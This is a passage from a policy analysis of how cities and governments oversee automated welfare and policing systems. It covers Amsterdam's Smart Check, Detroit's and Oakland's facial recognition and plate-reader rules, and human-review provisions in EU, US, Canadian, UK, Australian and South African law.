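After the pilot ended, caseworkers again decided whom to flag. The city's own measurement showed that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, calls ending the pilot "a decision to go back to the analog process". He points out that many of de Zwart's objections apply to caseworkers too. Van der Vliet does not dispute this, and says the Council had always called the existing process discriminatory.

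Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times. In a 2024 draft letter to the city council, the city listed its safeguards against bias in handling applications. A second person checks every decision, staff can take a course on working without prejudice, and the city doesn't ask applicants about their religion or origin.

These measures hardly address selection harm, because the second official checks the decision, not the choice to investigate. Even without questions about origin, a caseworker can guess an applicant's origin from their name. The letter reports 301 complaints about how staff treated people from 2021 to 2023, and only four complaints since 2020 whose description included the word "discrimination". The low count is weak evidence of fairness, because applicants can't see whom else the caseworker chose to investigate.

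The city could repeat the bias test it has already run on its caseworkers, which needs no predictive model.

De Zwart also asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

### Checking a system through its public register

Outsiders can also examine a system after a city has started using it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied what they could learn from the algorithm register of an unnamed Dutch city. They chose Avola, a program that applies welfare law as a set of coded rules and advises caseworkers on who is eligible.

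Eight people took part in the study: four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. None took part as a welfare claimant. Six joined workshops in which they corrected large printed maps of the people, rules and checks around Avola. The researchers then used the maps to work out how a wrong decision could get past each check.

Participants could learn from the register which data and laws Avola used, that a caseworker made the final decision, and how to complain or request documents. They could see that the city had assessed the risks to privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments found or who took part. The entry did not explain how Avola applied the law or what its error reports contained. One ombudsman employee said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

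De Troya and colleagues examined four safeguards on paper, without testing them on real cases:

- **The caseworker.** Outdated records could lead Avola to recommend a refusal, and a caseworker who believes that it simply applies the law might accept the recommendation.
- **The complaints procedure.** Staff might correct individual mistakes without noticing that many had the same cause.
- **The ombudsman.** The rights assessment mentioned "legal tests" of the program but did not describe them, so an ombudsman could not judge whether they were adequate.
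- **The courts and public pressure.** Critics would struggle to prove a systematic fault, because the city did not keep error figures.

The researchers obtained the rights assessment with the city's cooperation. In response to the form's question about errors, someone had written that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". The researchers found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but that answer would not have revealed a problem if there had been one.

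The exercise let outsiders find gaps in the safeguards but gave them no power to make the city close those gaps. It also left out much of what matters to claimants. An ombudsman employee noticed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

Smart Check's register entry has a similar gap. The version last changed in September 2025 lists the model as out of use but omits the pilot's results. It still includes the claims that the model selects applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally.

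## Detroit and Oakland: public consent after and before purchase

Amsterdam's Participation Council could advise the city to stop Smart Check but could not force it to. Oakland, California, gives public review more legal weight by requiring a citizens' commission to review surveillance technology, and the elected council to vote for it, before the police may acquire it. Detroit bought facial recognition software for its police in 2017, but the main public debate came three years later, when the contract was up for renewal.

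The software compares a "probe" photo, usually a still from a security camera, with mugshots and driving licence photos and returns people who look similar. Detectives then decide whether to pursue them.

### Detroit's purchase and the vote of 2020

Detroit's first contract, with DataWorks Plus, ran for three years and cost $1 million, according to WXYZ's *Detroit City Council votes to renew DPD's facial recognition contract*. Pandey and Saxena write that the city signed it without public input or council approval. But WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software* reports that the council did approve the purchase, which would mean that only residents had no say.

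The police used the software for nearly two years without any policy, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. In 2019, after heavy criticism, the Board of Police Commissioners approved one. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions and banned using the software on live video or at protests. An analyst had to verify each match and a supervisor had to approve it. The police also had to report their searches to the board weekly.

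Detroit's contract for facial recognition software expired in July 2020. FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit council approves contract to continue use of facial recognition software* reports that the council had postponed its vote to allow more discussion with residents, but the police kept using the software in the meantime (BridgeDetroit, 2020). When the council met in September, 32 people spoke, most of them against renewal. The council voted 6–3 to pay $219,984 for two more years, according to the Washington Examiner's *Detroit City Council greenlights $200,000 facial recognition contract*.

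A vote against renewal might not have ended the searches. The city already owned the software, as Biometric Update notes, and the new contract covered only upgrades, maintenance and licensing. Clare Garvie, a Georgetown University researcher who watched the meeting, said the police hinted that they would keep using the software without updates if they lost the vote, according to Input. The council could have banned the software, but this vote was only on the contract, and rejecting it might have left the police with an older, less accurate version.

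Councilman James Tate, a former police employee, argued for renewal because victims of crime had told him they wanted "any and all tools", the Detroit Metro Times reports. The police told the council they had used the technology 106 times, with 64 matches and 12 arrests, according to VICE's *Detroit Extends Contract of Facial Recognition Program That Doesn’t Work*. The software often produced a name, but these figures do not show how often the name was correct.

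### How the 2019 policy failed

The policy already said that a match was only a lead and could never be the sole basis for an arrest. The case of Robert Williams shows how easily officers could satisfy that rule. The software had listed him as a possible match for a man who stole from a Shinola shop in 2018. Detectives showed six photos, including his, to a Shinola employee who had not been there during the theft and had seen only the security video. The employee chose Williams, and the police arrested him and kept him in jail for 30 hours.

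The line-up identification largely repeated the evidence from the software's match. If six photos resemble the suspect equally, someone guessing has a one in six chance of picking any one of them. But Williams's photo was in the line-up because software had selected it for its resemblance to the video, so anyone comparing the photos with the video was likely to choose him. The analyst's check has a similar weakness because, like the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, an analyst who compares the same two faces as the software has no new information.

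Police also misidentified Michael Oliver, whose arms were covered in tattoos, and charged him over a stolen phone. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer proved the mistake, according to the Atlas of Surveillance's *Detroit Real-Time Crime Center* (2020). In February 2023, more than three years after the policy took effect, officers arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking. She was eight months pregnant and spent 11 hours in a cell.

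All three are Black. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* summarises tests by the US standards agency NIST, which found that most facial recognition algorithms misidentify darker-skinned people more often, although the most accurate ones now show very small differences. Better software would reduce this bias, but a line-up like the one in Williams's case would still not be independent evidence.

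### The settlement and the fall in searches

Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024 for $300,000 and a change in the rules. Police may no longer put someone in a line-up based on a facial recognition lead alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime, which closes the gap in the 2019 policy. The city also agreed to audit every case since 2017 in which police used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. The Blaze reports that a court can enforce the terms for four years.

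Detroit police made 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. The department attributes the decline to the new rules, which probably explain much of it. But the rules took effect only in August 2024, after the maintenance contract had lapsed and Woodruff had sued. Detroit says it has spent nothing on the technology since 2022.

Detroit's police department can still ask the Michigan State Police to run searches. The department says its reports include these searches, but nobody outside the department has confirmed this. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police how many requests came from Detroit, they quoted a price of $1,000 for the records.

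The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) is unusually detailed. Of the year's nine searches, one produced a lead, all nine were for Black men, and none broke the policy. However, the department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how many searches have led to an arrest or conviction, so residents can see from the reports how often the police use the software but not whether it finds the right people. The audit might help show this. In spring 2026 the department said the audit was finished but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

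### Detroit's ordinance and its emergency exception

In 2021 the council passed the Community Input Over Government Surveillance Ordinance, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. Mary Sheffield, who had called for such a law since 2017 and voted against the renewal, told WXYZ that the council would now need answers about how a system would be used, how long the city would keep the information and whether civil liberties were protected.

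The law makes an exception for "exigent circumstances". According to Pandey and Saxena, the police decide what counts as an emergency and the council approves the exception in closed session. Tawana Petty, who had campaigned against facial recognition for years, called this "a predictable slippery slope" because the police could keep extending an emergency. Some exception is reasonable, since a public hearing takes weeks and the police may need to respond to a kidnapping sooner. But the council could have limited the exception to a fixed period, after which the police would have to stop or face an open vote.

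A required hearing can also be one-sided. In 2023 Detroit police wanted to spend $5 million on cameras that read license plates. At the Board of Police Commissioners' hearing, only the police could give a presentation, and members of the public had two minutes each to reply, according to Outlier Media's *Residents do not trust police with license plate surveillance* (2023). CBS News' *Questions remain over the future of Flock camera use in Detroit* (2026) reported that the future of the city's plate readers from Flock Safety, a private company, was in doubt again in October 2026.

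### Oakland's rule

Oakland set up its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. Under a later ordinance, the council may approve a surveillance technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation and found that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safeguarded. The agency using the technology needs an approved use policy and must report to the council every year. Like Detroit's law, the ordinance has an exception for emergencies.

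MuckRock reports that by August 2019 Oakland had also banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. The ban avoided wrongful arrests like Williams's, at least from the city's own searches, but the city also gave up any leads the software would have produced.

The commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, so it depends on the police for information. In 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of breaking the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. If the commission can't see how the police use a system, it can hardly judge whether the system's benefits outweigh its costs.

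### The Flock contract

In 2025, Oakland police wanted a two-year, $2.25 million contract with Flock for about 290 plate readers. The commission refused to endorse the plan, citing Flock's record of sharing data with federal agencies (Briefly's *Oakland council committee rejects Flock surveillance camera expansion*). A coalition of campaign groups claimed that other Californian police forces had already passed Oakland's data to the federal immigration service, in breach of state law and the city's sanctuary policy (ACLU of Northern California's *Coalition Letter* (2025)). Flock says it disabled its national search feature for all Californian agencies in 2025.

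Two members of the commission resigned in November, and one of them sued the police. That month more than 100 people signed up to speak at a council committee, most of them against the contract, and the committee split 2–2, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). In December the full council approved the contract 7–1.

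Supporters had a serious case, including the police argument that cameras could make up for a shrinking number of officers. Flock lists Chinatown business owners and the Oakland branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, among its backers, so the dispute was not simply between residents and police. One councilmember, Ramachandran, said she had been sceptical of Flock "but we really need this". The council also added conditions, including safeguards against sharing data with agencies in other states and five independent audits over two years, according to Local News Matters' *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*.

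In August 2026 Oakland had still not signed the contract. Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026) interviewed a local blogger who regularly checks with the police. He did not know why the contract was unsigned, but suspected that the city was using the cameras under an agreement with the California Highway Patrol, the state's traffic police. If he is right, Oakland has the cameras but perhaps not the audits, because the council attached those to a contract that isn't in force. The annual report counted about 638 million plate captures in 2025.

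Both cities show a weakness in rules that centre on purchases. Detroit can use the state's facial recognition without buying any, and Oakland may be using plate readers through another agency's agreement. An ordinance closes this gap only if it covers borrowed technology and the city enforces it.

| Safeguard | Detroit | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Two years after purchase, then stricter ones after a lawsuit | A use policy that the council must approve |
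| Reporting | Weekly counts of searches | Annual report on use and effects |
| Required vote | Since 2021, for new technology | Before acquisition, after the commission's advice |
| Refusal | None for facial recognition | Ban on the city's own use of facial recognition |

Even when a council votes before a purchase, staff may already have chosen the vendor in practice. In neighbouring Berkeley, a staff report named Flock in November 2021, before any competitive evaluation and nearly two years before the council formally approved the technology, according to a police oversight board's review published by the City of Berkeley (2026). The board also argued that a city has the most leverage before it signs a contract (City of Berkeley, 2026). Oakland's council still has that leverage because it could withdraw its permission without breaking a contract.

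### The legibility trap

Researchers have long criticized agencies for consulting people without giving them power. Delgado and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 80 papers on participation in AI design and found that most projects were consultative, using communities as informants or proxies. Sloane and colleagues (2022) warned against treating participation as a design fix because it can't repair an unequal relationship between an institution and the people it affects.

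In an October 2026 study, Pandey and Saxena tried to explain why the problem persists. They analysed 22 documents about Allegheny County's child welfare score, Detroit's facial recognition and Oakland's ordinance. For each document, they noted whose voice appeared and where, which words described public input and official decisions, and what residents had said elsewhere that the document left out.

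Pandey and Saxena call their explanation the legibility trap. An agency can account only for what it records, and it chooses the categories before anyone speaks. It can easily log a worry about data security or the number of meetings held, as Allegheny County did. A demand not to build the system has no category, so it is left out of the record or becomes one preference among many. Better record-keeping doesn't help, because the agency still chooses what to look for. Pandey and Saxena add that being ignored for years wears people down until they can no longer take part, and they cite Petty's remark that she was "beyond exhausted".

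They think Oakland partly escaped the trap because its ordinance provides a binding way to refuse, gives a body outside the police the job of review, puts the burden of proof on the agency and requires yearly reports. Residents had won these powers before any particular system came up for review.

The argument fits Allegheny County well, but the evidence from Detroit and Oakland is weaker. The "official record" of Detroit's 2020 vote is a news report, WDET's *Detroit City Council Approves Facial Recognition Contract Extension Despite Opposition* (2020), which quotes Petty's objection that the city was using a racially biased technology against Black residents. A journalist's choice of quotations is weak evidence of how the council keeps its records. The City of Oakland's comment page for the Flock contract also preserves, word for word, residents' demands that the council reject it. The council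 could have read these demands, and it still voted for the contract.

The thesis still holds in a narrower form. An agency may record a demand for refusal in full and still have no duty to answer it. But documents cannot show why a decision was made. Pandey and Saxena say the Detroit council did not engage with Petty's argument, yet Councilwoman Raquel Castañeda-López voted against renewal because she considered the technology "fundamentally flawed and racially biased". Tate may have understood the same argument and given more weight to victims of crime. To learn whether councillors disagreed with the argument or did not consider it, researchers would have to interview them or compare their positions before and after the hearing.

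Pandey and Saxena also chose their three cases because the cases differed, which helps in developing a theory but can't show how common the trap is. The study also can't show which of Oakland's four conditions matters, since they all occur together in one city. The "binding no" is weaker than Pandey and Saxena suggest, because it belongs to the council. The commission only advises, which still counts as tokenism on Arnstein's ladder. Their Oakland documents end in 2024, before the council overruled the commission on Flock.

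### When a hearing was enough

Pandey and Saxena say a single co-design process would refute them if it gave a community real accountability over a public system without outside legal authority. That is a demanding test, and people without a veto can have real influence that falls short of it. For example, Amsterdam kept its model but dropped year of birth from it after the Participation Council objected.

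Milwaukee, Wisconsin, went further and gave up facial recognition. On 5 February 2026 opponents packed a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission and testified for more than three hours. Under questioning, the police admitted that they were still asking other agencies to run searches for them, without a formal policy. The next day the police banned the technology, saying that "public trust is far more valuable" (Morales and Gutierrez, 2026, *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee*). No law required them to do what the speakers wanted. In September *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* (Blake, 2026) reported that the police were still not using it, though cases that had involved it remained in the courts.

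The MPD's halt to facial recognition is the best evidence that consultation without a veto can work, but the police were under threat of a directive. A 2023 state law had taken away the commission's power to make police policy, but the commission could still issue directives to the chief, and three members had openly discussed doing so (Jannene (2026), in *Facing Pushback, MPD Halts Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). The police also had little to lose, because they had not yet bought a system, whereas Detroit's police already owned one. A chief who bans something by directive can probably allow it again the same way.

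Milwaukee's police union replied that removing such tools "risks shifting that danger onto Milwaukee residents", according to FOX6's *Milwaukee Police Department facial recognition technology banned*. That could be true, and Detroit's figures give a rough idea of the stakes. About 69 of its 115 searches in 2020 produced a possible match, compared with a single lead in 2025. Some of the people matched in 2020 were probably guilty of violent crimes, and others may have been as innocent as Williams. Detroit did not keep the data that would show how many were in each group.

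## Laws that require human review or consultation

Milwaukee's police gave up facial recognition even though no law required them to do what the public asked. Other governments have written human review or consultation into their rules. These rules differ in which step of a decision they cover, what reviewers are expected to be able to do, and whether an agency must consult affected people.

| Law or directive | Step it protects | What the reviewer must be able to do | Consultation of affected people |
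|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A significant decision made solely by computer | Intervene afterwards, in some cases | Their views "where appropriate", before a risky use of data |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Use of the system's output | Understand, ignore, reverse or stop it | Optional, before first use |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "High-impact" AI in federal agencies | Oversee the system and hear appeals | Feedback from end users and the public |
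| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decisions | Make the final decision if the impact is high | A question in the assessment before launch |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the person asks | As in the GDPR |
| Australia's disability insurance law of 2026 | Correction of a wrong automated result | Replace the result, but only if the reviewer is the agency's chief executive | None, though some systems need seven days' public notice |

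None of the six gives affected people a veto.

### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions if the person explicitly consents, if a contract makes them necessary, or if a law authorises them and includes suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A benefit office would usually rely on an authorising law, and Article 22 leaves the safeguards to whoever drafts that law. A benefit claimant may therefore have a weaker right to human review than a bank customer.

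Article 22 did not obviously cover the Dutch childcare model either, because an official reviewed every high-scoring claim. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, and the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA objected that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, and noted that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Had the court ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, even though the bank was unable to.

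By the same reasoning, a court might treat a benefit agency's risk score as a decision if officials almost always stop payments when the score is high. But the SCHUFA case concerned a private contract and two separate organisations, and a claimant would have to prove how heavily the officials relied on the score, which could be hard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals often disagreed with the model, but its bias still changed whom they chose. A court that looked only for close agreement between the officials and the score would miss that kind of influence.

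In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, which it presented as simplification. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objected that a company could then justify an automated decision simply by designing its service to depend on one. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. Her objection concerns contracts, so it matters more for banks than for benefit offices.

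The change now looks unlikely to survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop it. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists several changes to the GDPR in that position but none to Article 22. The proposal could still return in negotiations, which will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Article 22 remains unchanged unless the institutions agree to amend it.

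### Competent reviewers and optional consultation

The EU's AI Act puts more emphasis on whether the reviewer can do the job. A system counts as high-risk if, for example, a public authority uses it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An arrangement like Australia's aged care assessments, where assessors are trained but cannot change the result, would probably not meet the authority requirement. But neither article sets a minimum time per case or requires an agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors,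 so Green's doubts about human oversight apply here too.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Consulting representatives of affected groups appears only in the preamble, as something agencies could do. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty, so an agency that consulted nobody would still comply. The GDPR is slightly stronger. An organisation assessing a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", but it makes the initial decision about when that is.

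The AI Act would also have missed some of the worst systems. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules people have written, which probably describes Robodebt's averaging. The Act's high-risk duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in April Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported that the member states and Parliament both wanted to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include benefit scoring. The EU adopted the AI part of the package, with that new date, on 29 June, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The Commission had argued that companies and agencies needed technical standards that were not ready. The delay lets agencies use such systems on claimants without these safeguards for another sixteen months.

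### American and Canadian rules for agencies

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and provide human oversight. It must also offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate, and take account of feedback from end users and the public. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations.

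The previous memorandum, from 2024, required agencies to consult affected communities and, where practicable, let people opt out in favour of a human. The 2025 version dropped the opt-out and calls for feedback from "end users", who in a benefits office may well be the staff. The 2025 version binds only federal agencies, so it would not have covered Indiana's call centres, Michigan's fraud findings or Allegheny County's score.

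Because agencies largely assess themselves, their claims of compliance are weak evidence that the human check works. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar point about American rules, including new frameworks in Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana. An agency can show that it disclosed the system, completed an assessment and gave someone the power to intervene, even if that person has become used to agreeing with the system. In Spatola's research, assistance that gave direct answers led people to rely on it more over time, and they then missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after using a system repeatedly.

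Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements on a system's potential impact. Before launching a new system, a federal department fills in a public questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four impact levels. A computer may decide alone at levels I and II, where the effects are reversible, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where the effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. Higher levels also have stricter requirements for expert review and for explaining refusals. The directive covers simple coded rules as well as models that learn from data, so a Canadian system like Robodebt would be less likely to fall outside it than outside the AI Act.

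The scoring has an odd consequence. The questionnaire first adds up the risks as a percentage of the maximum. If the department's safeguards earn at least 80 per cent of the points available for them, it may deduct 15 per cent from the risk score. A hypothetical system with a risk score of 55 per cent starts at level III, which runs from 51 to 75 per cent. After the deduction,

final score = 0.85 × 55 = 46.75 per cent,

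which puts it at level II, where nobody has to make the final decision. Consulting people outside government earns some of the safeguard points. A department can therefore ask affected people for their views, be told that they want a human to decide, and use the consultation to help qualify for a system without one. Good safeguards do reduce risk, so some credit for them is reasonable, but the credit should not depend on a meeting whose outcome doesn't matter.

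### Britain's permission to automate

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU. The government replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 so that organisations could automate with more confidence. Organisations may now make most significant decisions by computer alone if they tell people about the decision, let them respond, and offer human intervention and a way to contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. These limits may still protect many people who claim disability benefits.

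The safeguards apply only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Ministers can define that phrase further in regulations. If they defined it loosely, an official's brief look at a screen could count as meaningful, and the claimant would lose the right to a proper review as a result.

### Australia automates judgement

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. The Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 65, 2025-26* (2026) reports 774,456 participants in March 2026. In May the government introduced a bill mainly to slow the growth of the scheme's costs, aiming for about A$55 billion in 2030 instead of the projected A$70 billion or more. The bill also let computers make "evaluative determinations", which involve discretion, judgement or forming a state of mind.

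Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, compare two invented rules in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*. One gives a benefit to every citizen listed in a database, which a computer can check as well as a clerk can. The other gives it to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, and someone has to judge that risk. Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly lets a computer exercise discretion.

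Brennan and colleagues analysed the bill as introduced. It listed provisions of the NDIS Act for automation and let the minister add any others. The chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme could replace a computer's result if it was not "correct or preferable", but could not delegate this power to staff and did not have to consider every request. If one participant in a hundred asked for a correction each year, the chief executive would face about 7,700 requests, or roughly 30 every working day. The bill left existing rights of review in place, but the chief executive is not allowed to review their own decisions, so Brennan and colleagues fear that internal review could be limited in practice.

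They also connect the bill to a planned assessment tool called I-CAN. Under plans reported in late 2025, staff would interview a participant but could not change the budget the tool produced. Staff could only ask for another assessment with different inputs. This would put them in almost the same position as the aged care assessors, whose override power the Senate has voted to restore.

The government wanted to automate to provide "high quality, efficient and timely services". Its explanatory memorandum also said that having a person oversee the final decision was an appropriate check when the recommendation was automated. Brennan and colleagues reply that nothing in the bill required that person. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) described the power more modestly, as a way to handle administrative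 tasks such as processing claims and payments. The bill allowed much more than this description suggests, although the agency may start with those tasks, and quicker payments would help participants.

Disabled people had a chance to object before the law took effect. In its submission, *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), the disabled people's organisation People with Disability Australia asked parliament to prohibit automated decision-making altogether. *Joint statement NDIS reforms risk real harm without proper consultation* called the time for consultation inadequate. On 1 July the House of Representatives added an independent review of the whole law in 2029 and a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, although seven days is hardly enough time to change a system.

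The Senate's amendments dealt with a different step, debt recovery. The agency must now tell a participant that a debt exists and why, give her 28 days to respond, and explain any decision to recover it (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, 2026). Recipients of robodebts had no such explanation. But the department's summaries of the amendments list no limit on evaluative determinations and no override for staff. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026).

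Australia authorised automated decisions before writing general safeguards for them. By 2024 it had 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions under particular laws, according to Brennan and colleagues. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials that a system needs express legal authority to make a decision under legislation, and that Senate committees will examine whether such decisions involve discretion. These checks make parliament look at each new power, but they don't prevent it from granting a broad one.

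The Robodebt inquiry had asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Public consultation on one ended in January 2025, and the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises it. In July 2026 the government again promised to develop a framework, as iTnews reported in *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. On 7 September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own version, which she describes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). OPAX's tracking page, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), still lists the bill as before parliament. According to the page's summary, the bill would generally forbid computers to make discretionary judgements, which the NDIS law had just allowed.

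Any framework would also need enforcement. iTnews reports that the information commissioner's office checked the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they automated decisions, and none published a policy on it. The public could not tell whether the other 19 had used their authority.

### New Zealand's social security bill

New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill was due for its first reading on 29 May 2026. The Green Party, which opposes the bill, says it would allow automation of any and all benefit decisions (Green Party, 2026). The party's spokesman, Ricardo Menéndez March, argues that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs this week, or whether the rules fit its situation. This objection is strongest for emergency help, where an official has to judge how urgent a need is, and weaker for a routine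 payment that depends on a birth date or a recorded wage. Legislators could reflect this difference by listing the decisions a computer may make, but a general power leaves that choice to the agency.

### South Africa's grant for people without income

South Africa introduced its Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020. It pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with no other grant and little or no income. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley writes that the government tightened the process in April 2022. People could apply only online, and the system checked their bank accounts and government databases. The agency often treated the result as final.

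One test of applicants' bank accounts treated any deposit as income. Suppose a woman without work receives R1,000 from her brother to buy medicine for their mother. The money leaves her no better off, but the test may classify her as not needing the grant. Unsuccessful applicants could appeal only online, which did not help people without internet access.

The government had estimated that the target group was 18.3 million people. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at first to 5.6 million in 2022, about 31 per cent of that group. Not all of this fall was wrongful, since some people had found work and others had not applied. About nine million people are now approved, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026).

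The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a civil society movement, went to court in July 2023. In January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court ruled that the online-only application, the bank checks and the flawed database checks were unlawful. He wrote that the government had fixed a budget and stayed within it by "reducing the uptake of deserving and qualifying people". He also ordered a plan to raise the grant and its income limit over time.

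The government said it was keeping ineligible people from receiving the grant, which is a legitimate aim, especially when money is short. But Kelle Howson, a researcher at the institute, told Daily Maverick that the treasury had set the budget without estimating how many people would qualify, and that officials added the barriers afterwards. If so, a more accurate database would have created a new problem for officials, because they would have had to pay more people than the budget allowed.

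The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the applicants put the rate of wrongful exclusion by the databases at 33 per cent and the share of appeals rejected at 99 per cent. If a third of refusals were wrong and people wrongly refused appealed as often as everyone else, about 33 appeals in 100 should have succeeded instead of one. Both figures come from one side in the case and may not cover the same refusals, but such a large gap suggests that the appeals did not correct the databases' mistakes.

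The court reserved judgment, according to Bizcommunity's *Sassa’s R370-a-month grant has its day in the Supreme Court of Appeal*. An appeal normally suspends a High Court order in South Africa, so people refused because of a deposit may have to wait even though a judge has already agreed with them. A human reviewer might have accepted one woman's explanation of one deposit, but could not have ruled, as Twala did, on the test that the government applied to everyone.

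### Selection, rules and data

Most human-review clauses apply only once a decision has been made. If Britain's benefits department lets a model select people for a Targeted Case Review but has staff decide every case, a court may never regard the selection as a significant decision. It is also arguable whether a system that only picks claims for checking "evaluates eligibility" under the AI Act. The SCHUFA ruling might help claimants if their payments stop when the score is high, as happened in the Netherlands, because losing an income is clearly a serious effect. It would help less if payments continue and the only harm is lost time and worry.

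Reviewers also have to apply the rules as they stand, as Dutch officials did with the all-or-nothing rule, and the powers in Article 14 would not have changed that. Software can also keep applying a rule that no longer exists. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 report, subtitled "when the law is changed but the system isn't", in which Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' payments. Someone has to compare the code with the law before the system's decisions reach a reviewer, and again whenever parliament amends the law.

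The AI Act and Canada's directive have separate requirements on data quality, but none of the laws in the table guarantees a reviewer the time or outside information needed to spot a wrong record. A review on request also depends on the affected person noticing a mistake. Brennan and colleagues cite an audit which estimated that Australia's age pension system underpaid people by A$1.33 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. A pensioner underpaid by a few dollars each fortnight has little reason to suspect a mistake, so she is unlikely to request a review.
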